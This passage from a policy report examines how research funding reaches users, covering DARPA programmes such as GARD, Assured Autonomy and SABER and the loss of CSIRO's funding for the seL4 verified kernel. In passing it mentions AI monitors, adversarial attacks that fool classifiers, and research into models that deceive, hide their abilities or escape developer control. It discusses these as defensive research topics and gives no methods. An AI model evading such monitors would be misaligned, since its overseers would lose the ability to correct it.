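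Supporters answered that commercial and military goals depended on each other. Speaking for the Pentagon, Kaminski (1995), in *Dual Use Technology*, told the Senate that the department had "no choice" but to merge its defence industry with the commercial one. The Potomac Institute's panel concluded that these projects generally could not benefit the military unless they also succeeded commercially. It agreed that military needs should decide which projects to fund, but wanted companies to be free to pursue civilian customers. It also observed that most projects addressed a military need, though the soldiers who would use the product had seldom identified that need themselves.

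The Congressional Research Service's *DOD's Dual-Use Strategy* (1997) explains that many members of Congress liked the idea of using commercial technology but thought a shrinking defence budget should go to traditional military research. Others doubted that any government agency could speed up commercialisation efficiently. Congress ended the project in fiscal year 1996 and then funded two smaller programmes with closer ties to specific military needs.

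The commercial requirement had also won the project little support. Companies found the awards small after sharing the costs, and many preferred tax breaks. Defence contractors did not always welcome having to team up with potential competitors. Competitive selection kept the project almost free of political favours, but it also prevented members of Congress from directing money to their own districts. Stowsky contrasts the project with a Commerce Department programme that the same Congress chose to expand, which had more than 40 manufacturing centres in over 30 states.

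An AI safety programme inside a defence budget could face similar pressure. Suppose it began by funding tools for detecting deception in any advanced model, and Congress then required each project to meet a military need. A team could still propose to test a targeting aid or an intelligence assistant, but it would find it harder to justify studying how a civilian model might escape its developer's control, even if a bank or an AI company had promised to use the results. The military requirement would then exclude more research than the commercial one did.

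### A guaranteed buyer instead of a grant

Grants of this kind help companies supply a technology in the hope that customers will appear. Stowsky argues that the government has done more to commercialise military technology by buying it itself. The classic example is the integrated circuit. The Defense Department and NASA promised to buy the new chips at high prices, which gave manufacturers a reason to build factories and improve their methods. In 1965 the Defense Department still accounted for 72% of an $85 million market, according to the Potomac Institute. By 1990 the market was worth $17.8 billion, and by 1995 the military's share had fallen to 1–3%.

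The turbo alternator had no such civilian customer. Stowsky was confident that the Pentagon would buy military hybrid vehicles, but no one planned to require or even encourage federal, state or city agencies to buy civilian ones. Clean air is a public good, so a city that paid extra for clean buses would capture only part of the benefit.

Stowsky proposed instead that a civilian department, such as Transportation or Energy, guarantee purchases at a premium price that reflected the public benefit. The main obstacle was political, since it is easier to win support for paying extra in the name of national defence. The idea also conflicted with the Clinton administration's efforts to make government buy more like a private company, and it would have needed a large budget. The Congressional Research Service noted that even the Pentagon, with less money for procurement, might no longer be able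 to create early markets as it had for chips.

A guaranteed purchase could turn some non-commercial safety research into commercial research. For example, a government could promise $10 million for a tool that finds deliberately planted sabotage in AI models. The tool would have to catch at least 90% of cases, with few false alarms, on models its developers had never seen. Halyard could take that promise to investors and name a customer in its SBIR application. The government would pay nothing if every team failed, and it wouldn't have to guess in advance which method would work.

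Even with the promise of a purchase, Halyard would have no money for salaries until it delivered, unless an investor accepted the risk. A larger firm could afford to wait. The buyer would also have to write a good test, because companies would build whatever passed it. A tool that finds planted sabotage, for example, may miss sabotage that arises naturally in training. A guaranteed purchase suits only problems that a government can specify, so research into why models deceive would still need grants.

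### Research carried by a product

Few of the project's awards resembled safety research that has no buyer. All nine of the technology development projects in Cooper's sample were meant to lead to usable equipment, software or services, as we would expect if the commercial requirement worked as intended. But the sample covers only winners, so it can't show how many less saleable ideas the rules kept out.

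One small exception was at the ship repair centre in Virginia. Its researchers worked on cheaper paint stripping, a way to keep sea life out of water intakes, and a model for testing pollution in the rainwater that runs off dry docks. The centre's officials named markets for the first two, but Cooper mentions none for the pollution model, which would mostly benefit people who lived near the water. The model seems to have received funding because it was part of a package that included things to sell.

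AI safety researchers could use the same approach. A consortium building a commercial evaluation service might include a university group that studies why models hide their abilities. The service would satisfy the commercial requirement for the whole consortium, so the academics would not have to claim commercial uses for their papers, and the company would get better tests. The cost share would be harder to manage, because the partners would have to raise at least a dollar for each federal dollar, including those spent on research they could not sell.

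The vehicle rescue tools suggest that such an arrangement might not last. The project's military purpose was to give explosives experts work after the Cold War. During development, Hi-Shear Technology decided that one product would do better with a different technology. DARPA cut the project's funding by $254,000 because much of the benefit to the defence industry had gone. Hi-Shear was meanwhile making and selling two metal cutters, with a potential market of 32,000 American fire departments. It had met the commercial requirement and, in doing so, abandoned part of the public purpose. An evaluation company whose customers were satisfied with simpler tests would have the same reason to drop the academics.

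## How DARPA research reaches users, and what happened to its AI safety programmes

The Technology Reinvestment Project was unusual for DARPA, which normally funds research without asking companies for matching money or a sales forecast. But DARPA has no laboratories, factories or troops of its own, and its programmes usually last three to five years. After that, somebody else has to pay for further work, so even a project that started without a customer may need one to continue.

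### The programmes of 1991

DARPA is famous for its part in creating the internet and stealth aircraft. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a report from the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, lists at least 124 unclassified products that passed from DARPA to the armed forces in forty years. But a list of successes can't show how often DARPA succeeds, or why. For example, nearly 90% of the products that transitioned in the 1990s had at least reached the prototype stage when they left DARPA. That makes prototypes look important, but the products that never transitioned may have reached that stage just as often.

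Suppose DARPA started 100 programmes and 90 of them built prototypes. If 30 programmes transitioned, 27 of them with prototypes, then 90% of the successes had a prototype. But 63 of the 70 failures, also 90%, had one, so building a prototype made no difference. The institute acknowledged that it couldn't rule this out, because it had not documented the failures.

Such lists also leave out successes. A company may spend years developing an idea that began at DARPA and stop mentioning where it came from. DARPA's programme managers typically leave after about four years, and the agency has kept poor records of what happened to their projects.

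To avoid both problems, the institute chose a single year, fiscal 1991, and traced all the new programmes it could identify. Of these 18, 12 transitioned. This 67% rate was twice the Technology Reinvestment Project's 33% and surprised the researchers, who had expected about 25%. Their earlier list of successes from the 1990s had included only half of the 12.

Five of the 18 were insertion programmes, which aim to get a technology into military equipment quickly, and four were consortia, in which companies share the work and the cost. Seven of these nine transitioned (78%), compared with five of the other nine (56%). Insertion programmes have a user in mind and consortia have partners willing to pay, so the higher rate may support commercial requirements, but only weakly, because the gap is just two programmes. If the 12 successes had fallen at random among the 18, these nine would have had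 at least seven of them about 31% of the time. The institute also suspected that companies sharing the cost had kept the risks down.

The 67% comes from only 18 programmes, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 84%. The institute, which did the study under a DARPA contract, also defined transition generously, counting a component that went into a weapon still under development even if no soldier had used it. It gave eight of the 12 successes the lowest of its three ratings for impact, and none the highest.

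Of the six programmes that did not transition, three had no clear objective, no transition plan and little support from the armed services. Two others faced hard technical problems, and research on one was still going on. The sixth worked very well, cutting the price of diamond material for cooling electronics from $1,000 a carat to less than $1, but the services would have had to redesign existing equipment to use it, and overheating wasn't a critical problem for them. A better method of training safe AI models could go unused for the same reason if developers had to rebuild their systems to adopt it.

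### Three paths out of DARPA

The institute sorted the successes by who took over the funding.

| Path | Who pays after DARPA | Share of 1990s products | Successes from 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A military buying office | 60% | 6 |
| Through industry | A company, then a military buying office | 30% | 4 |
| Through a military laboratory | The laboratory, then a military buying office | 10% | 2 |

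The Javelin anti-tank missile took the direct path. It grew out of a DARPA concept for a missile that attacks a tank from above, and the Army bought it after a competitive test. A Lucent device that converts light into electrical signals went through industry. Lucent developed it with DARPA and sold it for home internet connections in Japan. The Army then used it to replace mechanical gyroscopes in armoured vehicles, saving about $400 on each. The institute gave the highest average impact rating to products that went through industry.

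Moving to a laboratory was the least common of the three paths, and the products that took it had the lowest average impact. Yet it is the natural next step for research that is too immature to sell, as much AI safety research is.

One of the programmes that took it was SPEAKeasy, a radio that used software to do the work of several radios. It performed better than expected in an Army exercise in 1996. Six months later a new DARPA director decided that the agency should leave the field, and the programme lost its last 30 months of funding. The Army said it had no money to continue. The Air Force wanted a finished product but agreed to support the work at a low level.

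Then SPEAKeasy's programme manager happened to describe it to a Pentagon official at a retirement ceremony. The official set up a working group, which led to a radio programme for all the armed services. The Navy was the first to use the technology, though it had never contributed to its cost. SPEAKeasy counts as one of the 12 successes, but it could easily have ended in 1996 for reasons unrelated to its quality.

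### Why GAO could not calculate a rate

In *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), GAO tried to measure transition for a much larger group, 150 programmes that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal years 2010 and 2014. GAO could not report a reliable rate because DARPA had not defined or tracked transition consistently.

Nextgov's *Watchdog* describes one disagreement over whether a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships had transitioned. DARPA counted it as a transition because it had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the funding had ended.

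Definitions also make it hard to compare DARPA with other programmes. Defence programmes set up to promote transition reported an average transition rate of more than 70%, according to a 2013 GAO report. That is about the same as the Potomac Institute's figure for DARPA, which takes on riskier work. About a quarter of the projects counted as transitioned had gone to test centres and similar bodies for further development, and most of the programmes did not track projects after transition.

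GAO then chose ten of the 150 programmes at random and studied them in detail. The two factors that contributed most to transition were military or commercial demand for the technology and a link to a field in which DARPA had a sustained interest. Both were usually apparent when a programme started. Working with the organisations that might take over the technology also helped, as did achieving clearly defined technical goals. Ten cases are too few to show how much each factor matters, but they included programmes that did not transition, which can be compared with those that did.

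Defense One's *GAO*, an article about the audit, uses RadioMap as its example of direct demand. RadioMap shows how different users occupy the radio spectrum, and the Marine Corps was already testing it. The article contrasts RadioMap with DARPA's Robotics Challenge, a disaster-response robot contest whose main purpose was to advance robotics in general.

The second factor matters for research without a market, because a funder can't create demand but can keep working on the same problem. If DARPA follows one programme on AI robustness with another, it in effect becomes the next customer for the first programme's research.

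GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a "secondary priority" and gave its programme managers little training in it. The Pentagon disputed this, and a senior official called transition a "key focus". GAO recommended regular reviews of transition plans, more training and wider sharing of technical data. It later closed all three recommendations as not implemented.

### Explainable AI

DARPA planned its Explainable AI programme in 2015, called for proposals in 2016 and ran the research from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to help people understand why an AI system had made a recommendation, so they would know when to trust it. For example, an intelligence analyst might want to know why a system had flagged one pattern of activity out of thousands.

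Eleven teams built AI systems that could produce explanations of their own output, and another studied the psychology of explanation. One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, had a four-year contract worth nearly $8 million. Some teams found that training a system to produce explanations could also make it more accurate, although DARPA had expected a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. About 12,700 people took part in experiments on whether the explanations helped. The psychology team described how people use explanations but failed to build a working computer model of the process.

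According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme would end with a software toolkit that others could refine for "defense or commercial applications". DARPA therefore did not need to know in advance who would use the research. It chose the two test areas, intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, because they mattered to the military.

The toolkit did find a user when it became part of a Pentagon project to provide AI testing tools across the department, according to *CDAO JATIC* (2024), a post by Kitware, a software company that works on the toolkit. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the project, did not exist when DARPA called for proposals. In November 2024 Kitware announced a one-year award of $2.2 million to develop this toolkit and another for testing robustness. DARPA had been spending roughly that much each year on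 the Charles River team alone.

The version Kitware maintains is also much narrower than the original programme. It focuses on computer vision and produces saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a system's answer. An office that tests image-recognition software can use these maps straight away. Research on when people trust an AI system too much is at least as relevant to safety, but it's harder to turn into a testing tool. The results remain free for anyone to use, though the teams that produced them needed new funding to continue.

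Even the toolkit seems to have had few users in the field. Kitware wrote that its new work would support efforts to move the tools into "more operational environments".

### Assured Autonomy

Engineers usually certify an aircraft or vehicle on the assumption that it won't change much after it enters service. That assumption fails if part of the system keeps learning. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes a programme to provide "continual assurance", in which engineers make a case for safety during design and then keep checking that case while the system operates.

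The first phase lasted 18 months and ended around the start of 2020. DARPA (2020) reported early progress in demonstrations on land, in the air and under water. One team used a Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. According to the Assured Autonomy project site, the team simulated a defect in the learning component and added a separate monitor, which detected the problem and intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This approach is appealing for AI safety because the monitor can be much simpler than the system it checks, and therefore easier to verify.

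Other demonstrations involved Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle centre. Both are plausible customers, but testing the tools in a DARPA programme does not mean they will buy them. ExecutiveBiz reported that the programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said the tools still needed important work before anyone could deploy them. Boeing also took part in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme that put the verified operating-system kernel seL4 into military vehicles.

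DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, still described commercial and military use as expected. According to *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, the researchers had released their toolbox through a website for academics and engineers, and also planned to release it through the Pentagon's AI centre. They had also helped build a research community through workshops on AI safety and a competition for software that proves properties of neural networks.

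Researchers held the competition every year from 2020 to 2025, which let them compare verification methods on the same problems. It has no customers and needs little money, so it could continue after the programme ended. A count of military transitions would leave it out, though it may have done more for AI safety than selling the toolbox to one aircraft manufacturer would have.

### GARD

Small changes to an image or an object can make an AI system misidentify it, even when a person would hardly notice them. In February 2019, DARPA called for proposals for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme to find defences that would work against many kinds of attack, including new ones. Earlier defences had often failed because their designers had prepared for one attack at a time and tested them poorly.

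DARPA (2021) released GARD's testbed, datasets and evaluation tools to the public while the research was still under way. GARD also gave some of its tools to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, said the office was a natural partner because it could spread a tool across the whole Defense Department. GARD developed some of its new algorithms with researchers at Google, and anyone could use the open-source versions.

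GARD's funding ended at the same time as the handover. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was finishing. DARPA could have afforded to continue it. Inside Defense reported that DARPA had requested $409 million for AI-related research and development in fiscal 2020, about forty times the 2024 request for GARD. DARPA ended GARD because its programmes normally end, whether or not the problem has been solved.

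But attackers keep finding new methods, so somebody has to keep updating the defences. CDAO can do this for the systems the military uses, and an AI company may do it for its own products. Neither has much reason to look for a general theory of why neural networks are so easy to fool, the part of GARD's subject with the least obvious buyer.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge used prizes totalling $29.5 million instead of research contracts. DARPA launched it in August 2023, and ARPA-H, the government's agency for high-risk health research, joined as a partner in March 2024. Teams had to build AI systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The contest is further from this report's subject than GARD because it used AI to secure other software rather than making AI itself safe.

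It also had much clearer demand. DARPA (2024) put the Defense Department's direct spending on cybersecurity at $6.6 billion a year, and hospitals, banks and water companies all depend on open-source code. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported the contest. DARPA used SBIR to give seven small firms $1 million each so they could afford to enter, and one of them, Trail of Bits, finished second.

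In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 of the flaws the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws the organisers hadn't known about. The winner, Team Atlanta, received $4 million.

The finalists had to release their systems as open source, so adoption did not depend on sales. But the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software have little time to install a complicated new system, even a free one. So although security software had plenty of potential users, DARPA and ARPA-H offered a further $1.4 million to teams that got their technology into software used by critical infrastructure.

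### AI Quantified, SABER and other newer programmes

AI Quantified, a programme DARPA announced in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can and can't do. Today's tests show how a model performed on particular examples, while a guarantee would also cover untested cases. That would be valuable for safety if it applied to large models. The work is more theoretical than anything in GARD, and DARPA has funded it although there is no product to sell.

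SABER followed soon afterwards, and it is the programme for which DARPA has asked industry to build the battlefield red-teaming tools. It aims to set up a team that can attack the military's own AI systems under realistic conditions and report their weaknesses. The armed forces are the obvious customer because they will have to rely on those systems in combat.

It is too early to judge whether either programme's research will reach users. The Potomac Institute found that a DARPA technology typically enters use in the field five to twenty years after its programme starts. On that timetable, AI Quantified would get its first users around 2029 at the earliest.

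Another recent programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with logical reasoning so that people can check a system's conclusions step by step. The grants website Granted AI reports that each team can receive up to $2 million, and that universities and non-profits may apply. Teams must release their software as open source. SBIR has nearly opposite rules on eligibility and openness. If Halyard's founders had wanted to work on verification, they would not have needed to start a company.

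The LINC programme is closer to a finished product. It develops control systems that adapt when a vehicle is damaged or meets unexpected conditions. Aurora Flight Sciences, a Boeing subsidiary, worked with MIT to demonstrate one of these systems on uncrewed boats.

These programmes suggest that DARPA has a sustained interest in AI safety. Its work on robustness continued from GARD to SABER, and its work on verification from Assured Autonomy to AI Quantified and CLARA. This continuity helps the field more than it helps any one team, because researchers have to compete again for each new programme, which may address a different question.

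### From the Grand Challenges to driverless cars

DARPA's best-known commercial success with autonomous machines also began as a contest. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could cross about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert fastest. No vehicle got further than eight miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course in October 2005, and Stanford's team won $2 million. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules, and Carnegie Mellon won.

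TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits the 2004 contest with helping to bring about today's self-driving cars. The contest did this mainly by showing that the problem was solvable and bringing together the people who could solve it. In 2009 Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project, which later became Waymo. Waymo launched a paid taxi service in 2018, 11 years after the last DARPA challenge.

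DARPA did not create the demand for these cars. People already paid for taxis, and a company that could replace the driver would keep much of the money that had gone to wages. Google's large advertising profits also meant it could wait many years for a return. It spent about $1.1 billion on the project between 2009 and 2015, according to documents from a later court case. DARPA had paid out $4 million in first prizes in 2005 and 2007, after nobody won in 2004.

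In 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the armed forces' ground combat vehicles should operate without a crew by 2015. The forces fell far short of it, so the contests affected a civilian market far more than the military customer Congress had in mind. A rule requiring entrants to name a military buyer in 2004 would have directed them towards the wrong customer.

Safety research has a better market in driverless cars than in most other uses of AI. If a car hits someone, the victim can usually identify the company responsible, and a regulator can take the cars off the road. A company therefore gains directly from research that prevents crashes. It would gain much less from learning why AI models in general deceive people, because most of the benefit would go to others.

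### When the demand for a customer comes

DARPA's first director, Roy Johnson, rejected requiring a customer at the start. He argued in 1958, in a passage quoted by the Potomac Institute, that if somebody must establish a military requirement before the work begins, "by definition it is no longer research". In 1999 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly urged DARPA not to require support or money from the armed services at the outset, because risky projects seldom win early backing and the rule would bias DARPA's choices towards short-term needs.

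In its ordinary programmes, DARPA usually judges proposals on technical merit, relevance to its mission and cost. The need for relevance to defence restricts what it funds, but a theorist who can show that relevance does not have to forecast sales. SBIR awards are an exception, because the law obliges DARPA to consider commercial potential.

Customers may also influence the choice of projects informally. The institute judged that about 74% of the products that transitioned in the 1990s had responded mainly to a customer's wishes, while the rest began with an idea that DARPA then had to persuade customers to accept. These figures cover only successes, so DARPA may have started more customer-driven projects, or the other projects may have failed more often.

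The pressure to find a user is much stronger at the end of a DARPA programme than at the start. Explainable AI and GARD both started without a committed buyer, but both had to pass their tools to another office when DARPA's funding stopped. That office took the parts it could use to test military systems. So DARPA's ordinary programmes are less of a barrier than SBIR to starting non-commercial safety research, but they do little to protect it from being discontinued.

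Publishing the results reduces the loss, because another team can pick up the work later, but it doesn't fund the adaptation that most users need. DARPA spent nearly $200 million over 15 years on high-temperature superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cooled. Early development took 10% to 20% of the money, and the rest paid for fitting the technology to particular uses. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the extra $1.4 million for adoption was less than 5% of the prize money.

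## A verified operating system that lost its public funder: the seL4 case

An Australian team used Australian public money to build seL4, the verified kernel in DARPA's HACMS vehicles. In May 2021 CSIRO, the country's national science agency, disbanded the team, partly because it saw no way to build an Australian industry on the work. By then seL4 was in defence products, and carmakers were designing it into vehicles.

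### What the proof covers

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls the computer's memory, processor and devices. If it fails, nothing else can protect the programs running on it. A mainstream operating system has tens of millions of lines of code and, at typical error rates, thousands of faults, according to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026). Gernot Heiser, a professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), founded Trustworthy Systems, the group that created seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel keeps only the essentials and leaves everything else, such as file systems and device drivers, to ordinary programs. As a result, seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough to check by mathematical proof.

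The team described in formal logic what the kernel should do, then proved that the code behaves as described, with a computer checking every step. The proof, finished in July 2009, was the first such proof for a complete operating-system kernel. It took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify 8,500 lines of code.

A program can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is flawed, so the team went on to prove that a properly configured seL4 stops programs from reading or changing data without permission. They also proved that the machine code matches the code the programmers wrote, so nobody has to trust the compiler that translates one into the other.

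The proofs assume that the hardware works as documented. They don't cover the code that starts the machine, computers that use several processor cores at once, or timing channels, through which a program can learn secrets by measuring how long operations take. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the AI company Anthropic reported several problems in unverified parts of the kernel in 2026, and the developers fixed them in a new release.

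For a drone or a driverless car, seL4's main benefit is isolation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a drone whose camera software may have many unknown faults. seL4 confines that software to its own compartment. The software can reach the flight controls only through a small component that passes on a command only if it came from the ground station, so an attacker who takes over the camera software can't steer the drone.

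A kernel like seL4 can guarantee that a faulty learning component can't tamper with the monitor meant to overrule it. Engineers need that guarantee when they add a simple monitor to an AI system, as Boeing's partners did in the taxiway demonstration. The kernel doesn't improve the AI system's own judgement, so a vision system that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow will still do so on a verified kernel.

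### From NICTA to a military helicopter

The group did its early work at NICTA, a research institute that the Australian government set up around 2003. Heiser (2022), in *A Story of Betrayal*, remembers it as encouraging risk and taking a long view. In 2006 the group spun out a company, Open Kernel Labs, to commercialise an earlier kernel. That kernel ended up in about two billion mobile devices, but the chip maker Qualcomm had paid a one-time fee for it, so the devices brought in no royalties. This is a clear example of low appropriability. According to Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*, the American defence contractor General Dynamics bought the company in 2012, and its Australian office later closed. In 2014 NICTA's researchers released seL4 and its proofs as open source, which made adoption easier but meant that users didn't have to pay.

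DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested seL4 on an unmanned Boeing helicopter, the Little Bird. In 2013 professional hackers working for DARPA attacked the helicopter and gained enough control to crash it or fly it wherever they liked. The project team then rebuilt parts of its software around seL4, with Boeing engineers who were not verification experts doing most of the work. In February 2017 the helicopter flew again in Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safety of the flight. Klein and colleagues, including Heiser, helped build the system they describe, but the 2013 attackers worked for DARPA.

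HACMS also protected autonomous army trucks. In August 2021 DARPA took the programme's research drone to the hacker conference DEF CON and invited people to break into it. Trustworthy Systems' *News* (2021) reports that nobody succeeded.

By the time HACMS ended in early 2017, the group had a new employer. The government had stopped funding NICTA and merged it with CSIRO's computing researchers to form a unit called Data61. Heiser's account of the next few years is bitter and one-sided, but it describes a plausible way for a successful team to shrink. Because grants and contracts paid for much of the group, many of its members had fixed-term jobs, while most other Data61 staff had permanent ones. When money was tight, managers could save most easily by letting the fixed-term jobs lapse.

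Heiser had expected a gap between HACMS and the next large contracts and had saved money for it. He says that Data61 took these reserves after the merger, and that the core seL4 team lost more than a quarter of its staff within a year. In April 2017 a DARPA office director wrote to Data61 asking it not to cut the group's funding. The group recovered when several large projects arrived later that year, but it lost staff again as those projects neared their end. By Heiser's count in *The seL4 Report* (2022), the team went from 38 people in January 2020 to 26 a year later. He also says that in late 2020 Data61 returned a US Air Force grant for research on timing channels, weeks after accepting it.

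### CSIRO's reasons

CSIRO's *seL4 developers create open source foundation* (April 2020) praised the kernel's "growing list of deployments". Thirteen months later, the agency gave several explanations for dropping the team that made the kernel.

| Audience | Reason |
|---|---|
| The team, 20 May 2021 | The work did not fit Data61's new strategy, which would focus on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity |
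| Unions, 21 May | Data61 would leave areas that lacked critical mass, cutting-edge science "and/or" sufficient market demand |
| The press, 21 May | The technology was mature and had good support outside CSIRO |
| The Senate, 3 June | The technology was mature and open source, which made it hard to build an Australian industry on it, and AI was the priority |

The messages to the team and the unions come from Heiser (2021), in *Dishonest and Contradictory*. The other two have independent sources. The press statement appears in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*, which also reports that CSIRO had just announced $100 million over four years for five growth areas, including AI, and that the government had budgeted $50 million for a national AI centre at Data61. The reorganisation threatened up to 70 jobs, and CSIRO expected about 100 new ones to replace them.

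Larry Marshall, CSIRO's chief executive, told the Senate hearing it would be great if the team found a way to build a company around its work. He said CSIRO had concluded that this was "not really feasible in Australia, which is why we chose to discontinue the work". *There's more to it, Dr Marshall!* (Heiser, 2021) quotes long passages of the official transcript. The CSIRO Staff Association's *CSIRO Chief Executive justifies Data 61 job cuts* (2021) and Sadler give the main passage in nearly the same words.

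That sentence comes close to a commercial requirement, though CSIRO seems to have applied it to an existing team rather than published it as a rule. Marshall also reversed the usual argument for public funding by treating open results as a reason for the government to stop paying.

There is a case for CSIRO's position. A national agency spends Australian taxpayers' money, and if most of the people who benefit from a free kernel live abroad, the return to Australia may be small even when the return to the world is large. The claim that others now supported the technology is an argument about additionality. On this argument, if someone else will pay for seL4, CSIRO's money adds more in another field.

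### Heiser's reply

Heiser is an interested party. He founded the group, chaired the foundation that promotes seL4, and lost money and colleagues because of the decision. In his posts, he accuses CSIRO's managers of dishonesty, which outsiders can't easily judge, but several of his factual objections can be checked.

Heiser's main objection was that the research wasn't finished. In *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, he compared CSIRO's view to declaring combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. He listed remaining work, some of it unfunded, on timing channels, multicore processors, guarantees that urgent tasks finish on time, and cheaper ways to verify the software around the kernel.

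Later events support him. *seL4 in Australia*, a 2020 overview by the project's leaders, gave early 2020 as the expected date for finishing verification of the kernel's version for real-time systems. The central proof for that version was not complete until 2026, and then for only one processor design. Work on multicore verification and timing channels is still in progress. The delay could be due to the loss of staff or to researchers underestimating the problem, but either way much work remained.

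Marshall agreed that the team had outstanding contracts. CSIRO told its partners that it would honour the contracts, though it was dismissing the people who could do the work. According to Heiser, one partner ended a multi-million-dollar project after paying most of the cost, and the others moved their projects to UNSW.

Heiser also rejected the idea that the work couldn't support companies. The group's verification leaders had left to start Proofcraft weeks before the announcement. Penten, a Canberra firm, built seL4-based secure communication devices that the Australian Army used daily. Heiser also pointed to the carmakers and suppliers Li Auto, NIO, Horizon Robotics and Ghost Locomotion, which had all said they wanted seL4 or something like it for self-driving vehicles.

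This is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence against Marshall, who had asked about an Australian industry. The first three companies are Chinese and the fourth was American. Open Kernel Labs, the group's best-known spin-out, had also come under American ownership. Heiser's stronger point is that a country can benefit without building an industry. Australia's defence department was paying for a project to protect critical infrastructure with seL4, and a power station that resists hackers is useful even if no one exports the software.

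Heiser thinks CSIRO contradicted itself by citing weak market demand to the unions and strong outside support to the press. The "and/or" in the message to the unions means CSIRO may not have been referring to seL4 when it mentioned demand. Even if it was, both claims could be true, because companies can use a free kernel without paying anyone to improve it, so many users may bring in little research money.

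### The rescue

Less than two weeks after the announcement, UNSW's computer science school agreed to fund the team until the end of 2021. Li Auto and A*STAR, Singapore's research agency, were reportedly interested in acquiring the team, according to iTnews' *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline*. Heiser writes in *TS in 2022* (2022) that within ten months he had raised more research money than in any previous year, most of it from governments. The British government's National Cyber Security Centre began funding the group that June (UNSW, 2022).

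CSIRO was therefore largely right that others would pay, but they could not have paid in time. Heiser believes the group would have dispersed without UNSW's money. Even with it, by his count, ten people moved to other organisations working on seL4 and another ten left the field. By January 2022 the team had 22 members, nine of them new. The chance of other funding in the added-value formula was high over two years but close to zero over six months, so UNSW's fairly short grant probably added far more than its size would suggest.

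Data61 had already set up the seL4 Foundation in April 2020, as a non-profit under the Linux Foundation, to fund and steer the kernel's development (Linux Foundation, 2020). Its founding members included companies that used seL4, such as DornerWorks and Ghost Locomotion. The foundation could not have paid for the whole research team, but it let users pool their money and kept the project from depending on one employer. It became an independent Swiss association in 2025.

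Leaving CSIRO also changed what the researchers worked on. Heiser writes that the group had spent too much time at Data61 on applied work and helping customers, and that "pressure to earn revenue" had not helped. Some of that work had been necessary to get people to use seL4. After 2021, companies took over most of the development, and the group returned to publicly funded research. This is only Heiser's recollection, but it is a rare direct account of commercial pressure changing which problems a verification team worked on while it was still funded.

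### Funding and use in 2026

seL4 now has more users than when CSIRO dropped it. NIO has sold electric cars containing it since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. MEP uses it in a system that lets air traffic controllers talk to pilots, and it runs in national security systems. Adoption has still been slow for software that anyone can download. seL4 comes without a file system, networking or device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most successful users either worked closely with its creators or hired several UNSW graduates. His group is building a fuller system, LionsOS, to make it easier to use.

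These customers pay for little of the research. Trustworthy Systems lists four current sponsors: DARPA, the US Air Force's research laboratories, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and Germany's Cyberagentur, a government agency for high-risk security research. All four are public bodies outside Australia. NIO and Google are listed only as recent sponsors. Although seL4 has 17 years of proofs and a growing market behind it, governments still pay for most of the fundamental work, as Arrow and Nelson would have expected.

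One newer funder is specifically concerned with AI risk. In March 2026 the Foresight Institute, a Californian non-profit, gave the group a grant to connect proofs about other programs to proofs about the kernel, according to Trustworthy Systems' *TS News* (2026). The institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025) limit its AI safety grants to work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, including work to secure the systems that AI depends on.

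### Two explanations for one decision

Marshall's evidence to the Senate supports the view that seL4 lost its funder because it couldn't become an Australian business. But the message to the team mentioned only strategy, and the new money was for AI. If Data61 had simply decided to become an AI laboratory, it might have closed the verification group even if the group had had excellent commercial prospects.

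Neither explanation fits perfectly. Heiser says that Data61 kept its blockchain research, which isn't AI, and that few of its other projects could match seL4's economic impact. If so, it applied neither test consistently. Heiser's theory is that managers disliked an ambitious and outspoken group, and government budget cuts gave them a reason to save money somewhere. To separate these causes, a researcher would need Data61's assessments of every team it kept or closed, including AI projects without a market and non-AI projects with one.

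The case shows that having users is not enough to keep a public funder, since seL4 had the support of armies, carmakers and a DARPA director. It is much less useful for estimating how often good research loses its support, because seL4 is well known partly for having survived. A group that broke up in 2021 would have had no one to publicize its work in 2022.

The seL4 case is also weak evidence of how CSIRO would have treated AI safety research. The agency told iTnews that it planned to strengthen its work on trustworthy AI, so a team studying deception in language models might have gained from the same reorganisation. But seL4 belongs to the most saleable part of formal verification. Its developers could write down exactly what the kernel should do, and a hacker could test the result in public. Alignment theorists can seldom offer a funder an exact specification or a public test.

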